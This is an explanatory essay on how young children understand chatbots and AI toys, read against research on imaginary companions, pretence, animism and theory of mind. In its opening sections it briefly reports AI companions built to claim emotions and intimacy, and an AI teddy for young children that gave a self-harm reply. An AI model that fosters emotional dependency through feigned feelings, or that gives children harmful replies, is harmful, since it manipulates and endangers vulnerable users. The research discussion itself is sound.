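# How children understand chatbot minds, in the light of research on imaginary companions

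## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Children talk to dolls, stuffed animals and invisible friends, and psychologists have written about this for roughly a century. Programs that talk back are recent. Suppose a five-year-old whispers to her stuffed bear that she is afraid of starting school. The bear says nothing, or only what she makes it say. The next evening she whispers the same secret to a plush toy with a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a chatbot. The toy replies that new places can feel scary and asks what worries her most. A week later it asks how school is going.

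What does she take the second listener to be? She might see it as a machine that makes sentences, a character in a game she has agreed to play, or somebody who now knows her secret and cares how she feels. An adult watching could not tell which, because she whispers to both toys in the same way. The difference matters in practice because a child who thinks the toy's sympathy is part of a game can stop playing, which may be harder for a child who thinks the toy misses her when it sits on the shelf.

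The two toys also differ in how much creative control the girl has, meaning how far she, rather than the product, decides what the character is like and what it says. She has nearly complete control with the bear and much less with the talking toy.

### Chatbots, companions and toys

An AI chatbot is a program that holds open-ended conversation by text or voice and runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by having the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, and adjusting the numbers slightly whenever the prediction is off. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that its output reads like one side of a conversation. The program builds its reply to the girl one piece at a time, including the line about new places feeling scary, which nobody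 at the company wrote. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, the program picks one and adds it, and the model runs again on the longer text until the reply is complete.

The toy's apparent memory works differently from a person's, because in the usual design, talking to the girl does not change the model. Each time a reply is due, the program gives the model the transcript of the conversation so far. To carry something over to the following week, the product has to save old transcripts or short notes and add them to the model's input. A saved note such as "afraid of starting school" lets the toy ask about school, but if the company deletes the note, the toy behaves as though she had never mentioned it.

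An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), an interview published by UNICEF, describes companions that send the first message, recall personal details and describe their own emotions to create a sense of intimacy. A chatbot has a relational style when it claims feelings, closeness or friendship in this way. General-purpose chatbots increasingly offer companionship too (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), so a product's label is a poor guide to how it will talk to a child.

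An AI toy is a physical toy that uses a large language model to talk with a child. Typically, software turns the child's speech into text, a model on a distant server produces a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) reports on the spread of AI from chatbots into toys, dolls and robots that companies build to befriend children. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes one of these, a plush toy for three-year-olds whose maker nobody could identify.

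### Imaginary companions and pretence

An imaginary companion is a character that a child invents and interacts with regularly. It may be an invisible friend or a personified toy, which is a doll, stuffed animal or other object to which the child gives a lasting personality. The girl's bear qualifies if it has opinions and a history, but not if she only hugs it at bedtime. *Imagining Others' Minds* (Severson and Woodard, 2018) reviews research showing that roughly two-thirds of children between three and seven have an imaginary companion of one kind or the other. An AI toy fits the definition awkwardly because it comes with much of its character already in place.

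Pretence means acting as if something were true while knowing that it is not. Dore, Smith and Lillard (2015), in *How is theory of mind useful?*, give the example of a child who uses a banana as a telephone. The child projects a telephone onto the banana but knows throughout that it is a banana. This knowledge distinguishes pretence from error, but an onlooker cannot see it. Solitary pretending of this kind begins at 12 to 18 months, and pretending with others begins at around three years.

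Two more terms describe what children attribute to things, whether or not they are pretending. Animism is attributing life or consciousness to things that are not alive. Anthropomorphism is attributing human-like thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A child who believes a river is alive shows animism; if she adds that the river is angry with her, she is also anthropomorphising it. Anthropomorphism is not always entirely mistaken. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, notes that most animals have at least basic emotions, so an owner who calls a dog frightened may be right.

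### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

A child needs some understanding of knowing and feeling to wonder what a toy knows or feels. Psychologists call this theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want, know and feel. Their standard test is the false-belief task, and the best-known version is about a boy called Maxi and his chocolate.

1. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and leaves the room.
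2. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The child taking the test sees this and Maxi does not.
3. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks where he will look for his chocolate.

The right answer is the cupboard. To give it, the child has to set aside what she knows about the chocolate and work from what Maxi believes. Most three-year-olds point to the drawer. They aren't just guessing, because they are right less than half the time. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found performance below chance up to about 41 months, around 50% correct at 44 months, and above chance from 48 months. Children therefore usually succeed at about four, though the age varies somewhat between countries. At the age when American children scored 50%, Australian children scored 69% and Japanese children 40%.

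Some researchers doubt that four-year-olds pass for the right reason. From about four, many children start to fail a control task that looks easier, in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate and so holds a true belief. Perhaps they are using a shortcut (he isn't looking at it now, so he doesn't know, so he will get it wrong) that happens to give the right answer when the belief is false. Or perhaps the control question is so obvious that they suspect a trick. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations with 165 children aged four to seven. With the oddities of the control task removed, the children passed both versions, even in conditions where the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. This favours the traditional reading, that children pass because they understand beliefs. Evidence that much younger children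 can pass now looks weaker. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) reports that an influential test, which tracks where two-year-olds look, does not work reliably.

In the pooled results, children did equally well whether Maxi was a real person, a puppet, a doll or a drawing. They will reason about a doll's beliefs as readily as a person's when a story calls for it, but this does not show that they think dolls have beliefs. False belief and pretence both involve a version of the world that differs from the real one, but Dore and colleagues found inconsistent evidence that pretending teaches children about minds. In the one long-running study that could separate the two directions of influence, early theory of mind predicted later pretend play with others, but early pretend play did not predict later theory of mind.

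### Piaget's stages and their revision

In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1929), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the classic account of which things children believe to be conscious or alive. He described four stages in which children first treat everything as conscious, then only things that can move, then only things that move of their own accord, and finally only animals. Their idea of life narrows in a similar way, from anything active to anything that moves, then to anything that moves of its own accord, and finally to animals and plants. According to Airenti, this animism is implicit until the age of four or five, as when a girl of two complains of the wall that hit her. It then becomes a set of beliefs that a child will defend under questioning, such as that the sun follows people when they walk, and it lasts until about twelve.

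Piaget knew that questions can suggest ideas to children, so he looked for the same notions in what they asked unprompted. One boy of six and a half saw a ball rolling towards an adult and asked, "Does it know you're there?" Piaget also describes a child, apparently alone, who asks a road roller whether it has flattened all the big stones. He concedes that nobody could judge from one such remark whether the child was playing or really took the machine for a person, and the whispering girl is hard to judge for the same reason.

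Later psychologists suspected that Piaget's method had produced much of the animism. Gelman, Spelke and Meck (1983), in *What Preschoolers Know About Animate and Inanimate Objects*, objected that he had asked about the sun, the wind and rivers, which children know little about and which seem to move by themselves. Questions such as "Does the sun know where it is going?" were also odd, because they imply that the sun is the sort of thing that can know, and a polite child may hear an invitation to play. The researchers therefore asked eight three-year-olds and eight four-year-olds plain questions about familiar things, such as whether a person, a doll or a rock can see, eat or feel sad, and whether you can talk to a doll and a doll can talk to you.

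No child attributed any action or feeling to a rock. Most also denied that dolls could do things, and they gave good reasons, including that a doll cannot play with you "because it's not alive" and that it can talk "only if it has a string". In a follow-up study, a four-year-old who was asked whether a puppet can talk answered that you make it talk. Other work from the same period, which Gelman and colleagues cite, found that three-year-olds accept "the lady is sorry" but reject "the door is sorry", and that four-year-olds say worms have hearts but twigs do not. By three or four, then, children use movement, biology and feelings to separate living from non-living things.

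The samples were tiny, and the separation was easy to disturb. When the researchers left the rock out of the interview, three-year-olds correctly answered only 44% of the questions about whether a puppet could talk to them, play with them or hug them, compared with 97% among the children who were also asked about a rock. The researchers think that dolls and puppets, unlike rocks, belong to games, so a young child needs a signal that the questions are serious. Eight five-year-olds then answered the plain questions sensibly and went on to Piaget-style ones. Two kept answering sensibly, two became confused, and four began talking like the animist children Piaget described. One of those four said that flowers dislike the rain because they are afraid of losing their leaves. When the interviewer asked her directly whether flowers can be afraid, she said no.

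Severson and Woodard argue that not all childhood animism is play. They recall a girl in Piaget's book who always brought home several pebbles so that none would be lonely, and they cite studies in which children credited objects with thoughts and feelings in earnest. The revision of Piaget leaves unexplained why children who know that a thing is not alive still attribute a mind to it. There is a hint of this in the 1983 interviews, where three-year-olds were right about what dolls can do 89% of the time, but about whether dolls think and feel only 71% of the time. Gelman and colleagues attributed those errors to the children's vague knowledge of mental states. That may be correct, but a vague idea of what thinking is would also make a talking toy harder to classify.

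An AI toy makes the distinction harder to draw for another reason. The children in these interviews dismissed dolls and puppets largely because somebody has to pull the string or move the hand. Nobody has to operate an AI toy this way, and its answers fit what the child has just said. *Between living and nonliving*, a study of how young children judge humanoid robots, notes that most earlier research used items that are clearly living or clearly nonliving, so that research cannot show how firm the boundary is when an object has features of both.

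### Alive, minded, befriended

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three questions as one: whether the child thinks the system is alive, whether the child thinks it has thoughts or feelings, and whether the child treats it as a friend. The answers can occur in any combination.

Even children's answers about whether something is alive are hard to interpret. *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* separates being alive from animacy, which covers cues such as speech, gesture and unaided movement. A robot, which is not alive, shows more of these cues than a plant does. Researchers also disagree about when children can reliably tell living from non-living things, with some putting it at four or five and others at nine or ten. Children may also mean something different by "alive" than the interviewer does. One four-year-old told Gelman and colleagues that it means "to move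 and do things, like take stuff downstairs", a definition that could include a delivery robot.

A child who says a toy is not alive may still think it can be sad. Severson and Woodard cite several studies in which children attributed psychological states to a technology and, in the same interview, judged it not to be biological.

Friendship is a matter of what the child does, which can go beyond what she believes about the toy or be unrelated to it. Airenti argues that anthropomorphism in general is a way of interacting with a thing as if it were a human partner, and that it does not depend on any theory of what the thing is. Adults curse a door that sticks without thinking it sticks on purpose. On that view, the girl could tell the toy her secrets every night without holding any particular opinion about its inner life, and if an interviewer pressed her for one, she might make up an answer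 on the spot. Airenti's account probably fits the door better than it fits the girl who worried that pebbles were lonely, since she was acting on something very like a belief. But it does explain why a child who says without hesitation that the toy is a machine could still develop emotional dependency, meaning reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that is hard to stop and displaces other people or activities.

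## What children say about their imaginary companions

Children can treat an imaginary companion as a friend without believing that it is real. One family in Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson's *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions* (1993) usually waited for a large table at restaurants because their child insisted that the friends needed seats. Another parent towelled the friend dry at bathtime and pretended to fasten its seatbelt. Yet most children who ask for this kind of treatment tell interviewers that the friend is make-believe. People often cite that finding to show that children can talk to things without being fooled by them, so this section examines how researchers reached it and how well it holds up.

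### How researchers ask

*Imaginary Companions* (Taylor and Mottweiler, 2008) describes the method that Taylor and Mottweiler's laboratory at the University of Oregon used in hundreds of interviews over almost two decades. Researchers watch the child play and interview the child and a parent separately. They then compare the two accounts and ask follow-up questions about any disagreements.

Neither the child's account nor the parent's is enough alone. In the 1993 study, the parents of three of the 12 four-year-olds with companions had told the researchers there was no such friend. Aguiar (2016), in *The Biological, Psychological, and Social Properties Children and Adults Attribute*, points out that children may make up a friend during the interview. When Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2014), in *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics*, interviewed 159 five-year-olds,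 68 described a companion, but only 34 of their mothers confirmed it. The children whose mothers did not confirm it said that nobody else knew about the friend, often because it was a secret.

In the 1993 study, the interviewer began by telling each child that some friends are real, like the kids on your street, and that "pretend friends are ones that are make believe, that you pretend are real". She then asked whether the child had a pretend friend. Eleven of the 12 said yes. The youngest said no, but a parent had already mentioned Bla-Bla. When the interviewer asked about Bla-Bla, the child replied at once, "Bla-Bla is my friend."

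The interviewer next asked about the friend's age, size, hair, eyes and clothes. No child with an imaginary companion answered "don't know" to any of these questions, while six of the 15 children describing a real friend did so at least once. A child who is making up the answers never has to admit ignorance. But the children were not simply improvising. When a different interviewer asked the same five questions about seven months later, children repeated an average of 2.4 of their earlier answers for an imaginary friend and 2.1 for a real one. Some friendships had ended by then. One boy said that Tompy had been a good friend but was "defective" and had died.

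### How many children have one

Estimates of how many children have imaginary companions depend on whether researchers count toys and whether they ask about current companions or any the child has ever had. The most widely cited figures come from *The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children* (2004), in which Taylor, Carlson and colleagues retested 100 children three years after first seeing them as preschoolers. The University of Washington's *Imaginary friends most kids have one or more* (2004) gives further detail on the same study. The researchers counted a toy only if the child also said something psychological about it, such as "She is nice to me." The figure for older children comes from *Longitudinal outcomes of young high risk adolescents* (2010), by Taylor, Hulette and Dishion.

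| Children | What counts | Share with a companion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American children, at any time up to age seven | Toys and invisible friends | 65% | Taylor and Mottweiler |
| American children, at any time up to age seven | Invisible friends only | 37% | Taylor and Mottweiler |
| American preschoolers, when interviewed | Toys and invisible friends | 28% | University of Washington |
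| American school-age children, when interviewed | Toys and invisible friends | 31% | University of Washington |
| Five-year-olds, when interviewed | Toys and invisible friends | 43% | Davis and colleagues |
| High-risk twelve-year-olds, when interviewed | Imaginary companions | 9% | *Longitudinal outcomes of young high risk adolescents* |

Most children have an imaginary companion at some point, but on a given day most do not. The habit also outlasts the preschool years, which surprised researchers who had learned from Piaget and Freud that it should fade. The form changes with age. Toys accounted for 52% of the preschoolers' companions, while 67% of the school-age children's were invisible.

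The 9% at age twelve is only 13 of 152 children, all from a high-risk group, so it is a poor guide to twelve-year-olds in general. Another 31 said they had had a companion in the past, which brings the share who had ever had one to 29%. That is less than half the share that younger children report by age seven. The two samples differ, but many of the twelve-year-olds had probably forgotten their companions.

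Rates vary between countries too. *Reconceptualizing Imaginary Friends* (Adams, Stanford and Singh, 2022) cites a study of 443 children aged four to eight in which the share with a companion ranged from 5% in Nepal to 34% in the Dominican Republic. *A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia* (Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 291 British and Chinese adults, and 56% of the British and 40% of the Chinese remembered having a companion as children. Invisible friends account for the whole gap, since 30% of the British and 8% of the Chinese recalled one. Personified toys were slightly more common in China, at 31% against 25%. Memory fades, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but studies of children in China and Japan also find more personified toys than invisible friends.

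The characters are varied. Among some 600 descriptions that Aguiar cites, 40% were of toys and the rest were of invisible friends, most often ordinary people. Taylor and Mottweiler's collection includes a flying dolphin called Dipper who lived on a star and never slept. Another child had Nobby, a 160-year-old businessman who visited between trips to Portland and Seattle whenever the child wanted to "talk things over".

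### Do they know that the friend is pretend?

Taylor and Mottweiler firmly conclude that children know their imaginary companions are not real, partly because many children say so themselves. In about 40% of interviews, the child remarked unprompted that the friend was not real. A four-year-old who was asked how she met her friend answered, "I didn't. I made it up." A five-year-old boy said that when his friend is away, "He goes into my head." Some children worry that the adult has misunderstood. In Science Friday's *The Truth About Imaginary Friends*, Taylor recalls them asking, "You know it's just a pretend little girl?"

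The researchers also searched interviews with 86 children who had invisible friends for any hint that a child believed the friend was real. One girl seemed to think so, and two other children were a little unclear. The other 83, or 97%, showed no confusion.

Three things weaken this evidence somewhat. The interviewer usually says "pretend" first, so a child who answers "it's just pretend" may be repeating the adult's word. The opening question may also screen out children who would be confused, because a child who thinks her friend is real could truthfully say that she has no pretend friends. One five-year-old said no, then added that she had a house ghost. When the interviewer asked whether the ghost was pretend or real, she said pretend. Finally, a child who shows no confusion during an interview has not necessarily shown that she understands.

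The first objection does not explain everything the children say, because nobody had suggested to the four-year-old that she made her friend up, or to the boy that his friend lived in his head. The second objection is somewhat weaker because parents answer separately and can mention friends the child has not, as happened with Bla-Bla.

Interviews in Mashhad, Iran, provide a partial check because they opened differently, by asking whether the child had a friend whom only he or she could see. For *The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children*, Yazdi Panah, Zareei Mahmoodabadi and Dehghani (2023) interviewed 34 only children aged six to nine. Some children still described themselves as the author. A seven-year-old boy said that his friends did not bother him "because I control them, and I write their story". But a nine-year-old girl said that God had seen she was getting tired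 and had sent her friend to help. The researchers did not count how many children spoke in each way.

Her answer points to what is probably the largest gap in the evidence. Taylor and Mottweiler say they interviewed mainly middle-class Euro-American families, in which adults generally agree that such friends are imaginary. Adams and colleagues describe a researcher who went to India to compare imaginary friends there with American ones. Adults told her that children did talk to invisible companions, but that these belonged to a spiritual realm or to the child's past life. Adams and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop assuming that every invisible companion is pretend, though they make an exception for toys, which they regard as plainly pretend play. Even someone who doubts that the spirits exist can accept that children learn from adults what kind of thing an invisible friend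 is.

Asking more directly does not help much. In the 1993 study, children used a toy telephone to invite their friend to the laboratory and then answered questions about who could see and touch the visitor. Most of those with imaginary companions said that somebody could. So did ten of the 13 children without companions, who had pretended that a real friend was visiting. Several of these children had needed a lot of coaxing to pretend at all, so they can hardly have believed that the friend was there. The experimenter had been playing along, and the children seem to have taken her questions as part of the game. The researchers recommended that somebody who has taken no part in the game should ask such questions, which is sensible advice for anyone interviewing a child about a talking toy.

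The same team tested whether children with companions are worse in general at telling fantasy from reality. They asked, for instance, whether a boy with a real cookie or a boy pretending to have one could eat his cookie, and whether a pig could play the banjo in real life. The 12 children with companions and the 14 without did about equally well, though a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

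These children probably do know that their friend is pretend, at least in the families that researchers have studied most. It is less clear that they would think the same of a toy that answers. One of the two children whose answers were unclear said of a friend, "Sometimes he turns real and he talks real so everybody can hear him." A four-year-old said that her friend "does not talk because she's not a real baby". Both children treated talking aloud, which an AI toy does, as a sign of being real, though two remarks are weak evidence.

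### Friends who misbehave

Many imaginary companions are difficult or unreliable, although adults tend to suppose that a made-up friend would be loyal, agreeable and always available. Taylor and Mottweiler heard about friends who argue, boss the child around, talk too loudly, refuse to share and turn up when they feel like it. "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair," one child complained. When a child in the 1993 study telephoned her friend, the friend had to come from across town and took about eight minutes to arrive. In Mashhad, one girl's companions frightened her at night with snakes and spiders. Another girl's friend urged her to say bad things to her father when he shouted at her, but she refused because it would hurt his feelings.

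Aguiar reports that researchers read such disobedience as a measure of how independent the friend feels to the child, rather than as proof that the child believes the friend is real, and that they consider it normal. Novelists and their readers also get upset by characters they know to be invented. A child may therefore have complete creative control and still feel that the friend has a will of its own. Children can often take back control, too. A nine-year-old boy in Mashhad said that he locks his friends in his toy basket when they bother him.

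Many children invent imaginary companions who are unruly and difficult. This undermines the argument that an always-agreeable chatbot merely gives children what they would invent for themselves.

### What the friends are for

Taylor and Mottweiler say that children create imaginary companions more often because they enjoy it than because they are unhappy, and that children who do so tend to be less shy than others. Carlson, in the University of Washington's account, suggests that companions also let children rehearse awkward situations such as a quarrel. Nursery World's *Imaginary friends help young children to thrive* describes a six-year-old who disliked swimming lessons and invented a duck to swim widths with him, because he needed a friend that could swim. Aguiar cites research in which blind children invented sighted friends who could read the mail and find hidden things.

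Children also often mention comfort and loneliness. A seven-year-old girl in Mashhad said that when her parents argue, she goes to her room, cries and talks to her friend. An eight-year-old boy told his friend things that nobody else knew, confident that they would stay secret because only he could see the friend. Several children said the friend stood in for a brother or sister. This study cannot show that loneliness produces imaginary companions, because the researchers chose only children who already had one. The attachment can also be painful. One girl worried that her friends might never come back, and a boy said he felt depressed when his did not come.

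The psychologist Tracy Gleason and her colleagues have compared these friendships with real ones in three studies that Aguiar reviews. In one, four-year-olds chose among their parents, siblings, best friend and imaginary companion to say who helped them, whom they looked after, whom they quarrelled with and who was in charge. They were more likely to say that they looked after the companion than the best friend, but overall they rated the two much alike. In another, four- and five-year-olds rated classmates and companions on qualities such as affection and reliability. Companions were rated about the same as mutual friends and higher than classmates whose friendship with the child was one-sided. Finding no difference does not prove that two relationships are the same, particularly when small children are answering abstract questions, but children evidently do not treat an imaginary friend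 as a lesser one merely because it is pretend.

In Gleason's third study, 80% of mothers of children with a personified toy described the child as looking after it, while 57% of mothers of children with an invisible friend described the child and the friend as equals. An AI toy resembles both kinds of companion, because it has the body of something that children usually look after and offers advice like a competent friend.

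Looking after a toy may itself comfort a child. Aguiar describes an experiment with Israeli children aged two to seven who had spent part of the 2006 war in temporary camps and were showing signs of stress, including trouble sleeping. Researchers gave some of them a stuffed dog, told them that it was far from home and needed care, and asked them to hug it and sleep with it. In the comparison group, parents received a standard educational programme. After three weeks, the children with the dog had fewer and milder symptoms, and those most attached to it had the fewest. Adults had made up the start of the dog's story, as a company does for an AI toy, but the dog didn't talk, and the children comforted it.

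### Are these children better at understanding minds?

A child with an imaginary friend spends a lot of time working out what somebody else thinks and wants, so she might become better at it. In a 1997 study of 152 preschoolers, Taylor and Carlson reported that those with companions or other strong fantasy habits did better on theory-of-mind tasks. Some tasks tested false belief. In another, the experimenter showed the child a picture, covered all but a small part, and asked whether a newcomer could tell what the picture showed.

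Later studies have not always found this advantage. Davis, Meins and Fernyhough gave 159 five-year-olds six standard tasks. Children with a companion passed 4.2 on average and those without passed 4.0, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for vocabulary, sex and family background. The researchers suggest that the 1997 tasks tested children's ability to see things from another viewpoint more than their understanding of beliefs.

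When asked to describe a real best friend, children with imaginary companions mentioned the friend's thoughts, feelings or wishes in about 30% of their descriptions, compared with 13% for the other children, who talked more about things like hair colour or riding a bicycle. How often a child mentioned these mental states was unrelated to her score on the six tasks. The ability to reason about minds is evidently separate from the inclination to think about them, so a child who passes a false-belief test may not be much more likely to wonder how her toy is feeling.

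It is also unclear which comes first. Mothers who confirmed a companion said it had existed for about two years on average. That is probably longer than the child had known her school friends, so thinking about those friends is unlikely to have given rise to the companion. But Moriguchi, Kanakogi and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status*, found a possible forerunner in babies. They showed 19 Japanese infants films of a hand or a mechanical claw reaching for a toy, and tracked whether the baby looked at the toy before the hand or claw got there. Babies who were quicker to anticipate the claw were more likely to have companions at age four, but there was no such link for the hand. With so few babies, 15 of whom went on to have a companion, this is little more than a lead for further research. The same researchers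 also cite a longer study in which having a companion at three predicted better false-belief scores later, so the influence may run both ways.

Many psychologists have thought that autistic children pretend less and find other minds harder to read. In an earlier survey, 16% of parents of autistic children reported an imaginary companion. Davis, Slater and colleagues (2022), in *Autistic children who create imaginary companions*, asked 124 parents of older autistic children, aged five to twelve, and 49% said that their child had created one. These 49% rated their children higher than the other parents did on understanding minds (66 against 56, on a scale from 21 to 84) and on social skills (88 against 72, on a scale from 35 to 140). The children with companions had no more close friends than the others, but they were keener to make some.

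The same parent reported both the companion and the skills, so part of the link may arise because parents who pay close attention to their child's inner life notice more of both. Some parents also finished the questionnaire faster than the researchers expected. Still, the results count against the assumptions that autistic children cannot create imaginary companions and that having one is a sign that something is wrong.

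### Adolescents

People worry more when an older child has an imaginary friend, and the study of high-risk twelve-year-olds partly supports that worry. The 13 who had a companion at the time were less popular with classmates than the others, and their parents reported more behaviour problems. But they also used more positive coping strategies, and by the end of high school they were doing better than the rest of the group on a combined measure that, according to Aguiar, covered finishing school, arrests, substance abuse and mental-health diagnoses.

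The companion may have helped them cope. It is equally possible that the children who invent companions under strain are resourceful ones who would have done well anyway. With only 13 children, a couple of different outcomes could have changed the findings. The study gives a reason not to treat a teenager's imaginary friend as a symptom. It is much less reassuring about a teenager who relies on an AI companion, because these 13 had to invent their friends, and that effort may have been part of what helped.

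## Theories of what children are doing when they befriend a machine

The girl with the talking toy might ask it at breakfast whether it was lonely overnight. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies and found that children ask chatbots about their age, their favourite things and whether they are happy. If she had asked an invisible friend, an adult could reasonably assume that she was playing, because nearly all the children in the interviews knew that such friends were pretend. When she asks the toy, there are at least four possible explanations. An adult could try to tell them apart by asking her whether the toy was really lonely or just pretend, and whether switching it off hurts it.

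### She is pretending

Severson and Woodard describe a mechanism that the psychologist Paul Harris proposed for this kind of play. The girl simulates a state of mind by imagining what it would be like to sit alone on a shelf all night, then projects that state onto the toy. Harris thinks people understand each other in the same way. Psychologists call this view simulation theory. Its main rival holds that children reason about minds using something like a scientific theory, which they revise as evidence comes in.

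Even if the girl's question comes from simulation, she is pretending only if she also knows that she invented the loneliness. Severson and Woodard suspect that simulation also produces sincere beliefs about the feelings of objects. In their study of 90 children aged five, seven and nine, those who often played with an invisible friend were more inclined than the others to attribute minds to technology and inanimate nature.

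The Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark makes that knowledge central, arguing that people who chat with a machine are jointly pretending and know it. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, extend the idea to robots, puppets and virtual assistants, which they say people treat as depictions of somebody. On this view the girl keeps track of two layers at once, a speaker inside a toy playing a recorded or synthetic sentence and a character telling her about its night. She responds to the character while understanding that it is a toy.

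Clark and Fischer's best evidence is how quickly adults move between the layers. When a robot with no arms proposed a toast to three Danes, one of them said "Cheers" and raised her glass. She then turned away and talked about other things in Danish, a language the robot had not been using. That would have been rude in front of a person. Children have some of this skill. By three or four they can step out of a game to give stage directions ("Pretend I'm a witch") and step back in. But Clark and Fischer also note that children don't separate fictional worlds as adults do until they are seven or older, and leave open what children understand about robots at each age.

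If the girl is pretending, she should say that the toy was only pretend lonely and that switching it off doesn't hurt it. If she thinks the game is still going, she might say it hurts terribly, so the adult has to make clear that the game is over.

### She is applying her theory of mind too widely

A child who befriends a machine may sincerely believe it has a mind. A five-year-old has only recently become good at working out what other people think and feel, and she may be using that skill on things that have no thoughts or feelings. Severson and Woodard list this as one of several compatible causes of anthropomorphism. They cite research suggesting that even infants attribute minds to anything that moves by itself and reacts to what happens around it. A toy that answers questions meets at least the second condition.

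The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Children anthropomorphise more readily in the preschool years, when theory of mind develops fastest. But in one study of four- to six-year-olds, children who passed a false-belief task anthropomorphised more on one measure, while the link was not significant with other measures. A study that Severson and Woodard cite found that autistic adults personify objects more than other adults do. If the explanation were right, they would presumably do so less, because they often find theory-of-mind tasks difficult.

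A girl who is over-applying her theory of mind should answer "really", and she may well think that switching the toy off hurts or upsets it. She should also change her mind as she learns which things have feelings. Jayathilake and Ma describe a proposal by Hong and colleagues that a chatbot's mistakes and breakdowns speed this up, because they clash with the child's idea of what she is talking to. If so, a more fluent toy would give her fewer reasons to reconsider.

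### She is being sociable out of habit

People ask each other how they slept without much thought, and she may be doing the same. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. In one experiment, adults gave a computer tutor kinder feedback when the computer itself asked for it than when they filled in a paper form. In another, adults who learned facts from a computer with a male voice later said it knew more about technology than romance, while those who heard a female voice said the reverse. Yet when asked directly, participants said it was inappropriate to attribute human traits to computers. Nass and Moon concluded that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate social behaviour could explain such results, which conflicts with both explanations above.

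The politeness result may not have lasted. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors") reports a direct replication that found no such effect, and proposes that people behave this way only with new technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts this explanation but predicts that chatbots will still trigger the effect, since they are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any failure to find the effect can be attributed to familiarity.

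Clark and Fischer object that an automatic response should appear in nearly everyone. In one study, 97% of participants returned a robot's greeting, but the figure was 78% in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% for a talking wheelchair.

If the girl asked her question out of habit, she should say, when made to think about it, that the toy wasn't really lonely and that switching it off doesn't hurt it. She may still ask the toy the same question tomorrow. But most of the evidence for this explanation comes from adults. Severson and Carlson (2010) point out in *Behaving as or behaving as if?* that children, unlike most adults, often still say a robot has feelings when an interviewer asks them to consider it.

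### She has a new category for it

The psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues suggested in 2004 that children may come to see sophisticated robots as neither alive nor not alive. In one study, 21% of children aged seven to fifteen said that a robot dog was alive, while 74% said that it could have feelings. Kahn and colleagues suggest that children who answer this way may be describing a kind of thing for which older people have no category, though adults tend to read the answers as confusion.

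That is a large claim, and Severson and Carlson say that it needs at least five forms of evidence:

1. Children's descriptions cut across the usual categories, for example by allowing that a robot thinks but not that it grows.
2. The children mean what they say. Evidence of pretence would undermine the claim, because a category of this kind reflects what a person thinks actually exists.
3. Children see the robot's abilities as doing the same job as a person's by different means, much as a fish breathes through gills and a person through a nose.
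4. The attributions survive as children grow up, although they may become more refined.
5. Children who grow up with sophisticated robots are more likely than earlier generations to see them as unique beings.

In 2010 Severson and Carlson thought early studies supported the first point and regarded the second as open. They saw a hint of the fourth in a study where five-year-olds said robots have no brains, while seven- and eleven-year-olds said a robot has a brain unlike a human's. Testing the fifth requires following children born in different years as they grow up.

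Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2023), in *Children's interactions with virtual assistants*, reply to Clark and Fischer that people who are used to voice assistants may come to see robots as a unique kind of social agent rather than as depictions. Festerling and Siraj (2020), in *Alexa, what are you?*, studied 27 children aged six to ten and argue that researchers should start from what children understand by "human" and "machine".

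Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, doubts that robots are exceptional in fitting badly into a division between living beings and objects. Plants, germs and spirits also fit badly, and people have lived with them for much longer. She proposes also asking which causes a child thinks can affect a thing. Past the youngest ages, children explain robots in terms of psychological causes such as goals and social causes such as relationships, but seldom biological causes such as illness.

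Weisman's distinction suggests how a girl who has formed a new category for such toys might answer. She could say that the toy was really lonely, but in the way that robots are. She could also say that switching it off would not injure it, because it does not have the right kind of body, but that it might mind. At ten she would still give much the same answers, whereas a child who had merely over-applied her theory of mind should have stopped giving them by then.

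### What her answers could settle

The two follow-up questions are more useful for identifying sincere belief than for choosing among the four explanations. The answers "just pretend" and "no" fit both play and habit. To tell these apart, the adult could invite the child to change the story, perhaps so that the toy had a party overnight. A child who was pretending should find this easy, while one who had asked out of habit would have no story to change. The answer "really" fits both an over-applied theory of mind and a new category, and only watching the child over several years would show which.

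The word "hurt" is also ambiguous because it can mean injury or distress. Researchers could avoid this by asking children separately whether switching the toy off damages it and whether it makes the toy sad.

A child may give a clear answer about what she was doing when she talked to a machine and still be wrong. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, argues that people may have little insight into how they interpret a robot, so their reports may be incomplete or inaccurate. He is criticizing Clark and Fischer's theory, but the same problem affects any interview that asks a child whether she was pretending. She may also do different things on different days, or begin by playing and start to wonder about the machine when it gives a surprisingly good answer.

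### Why some machines seem to have minds

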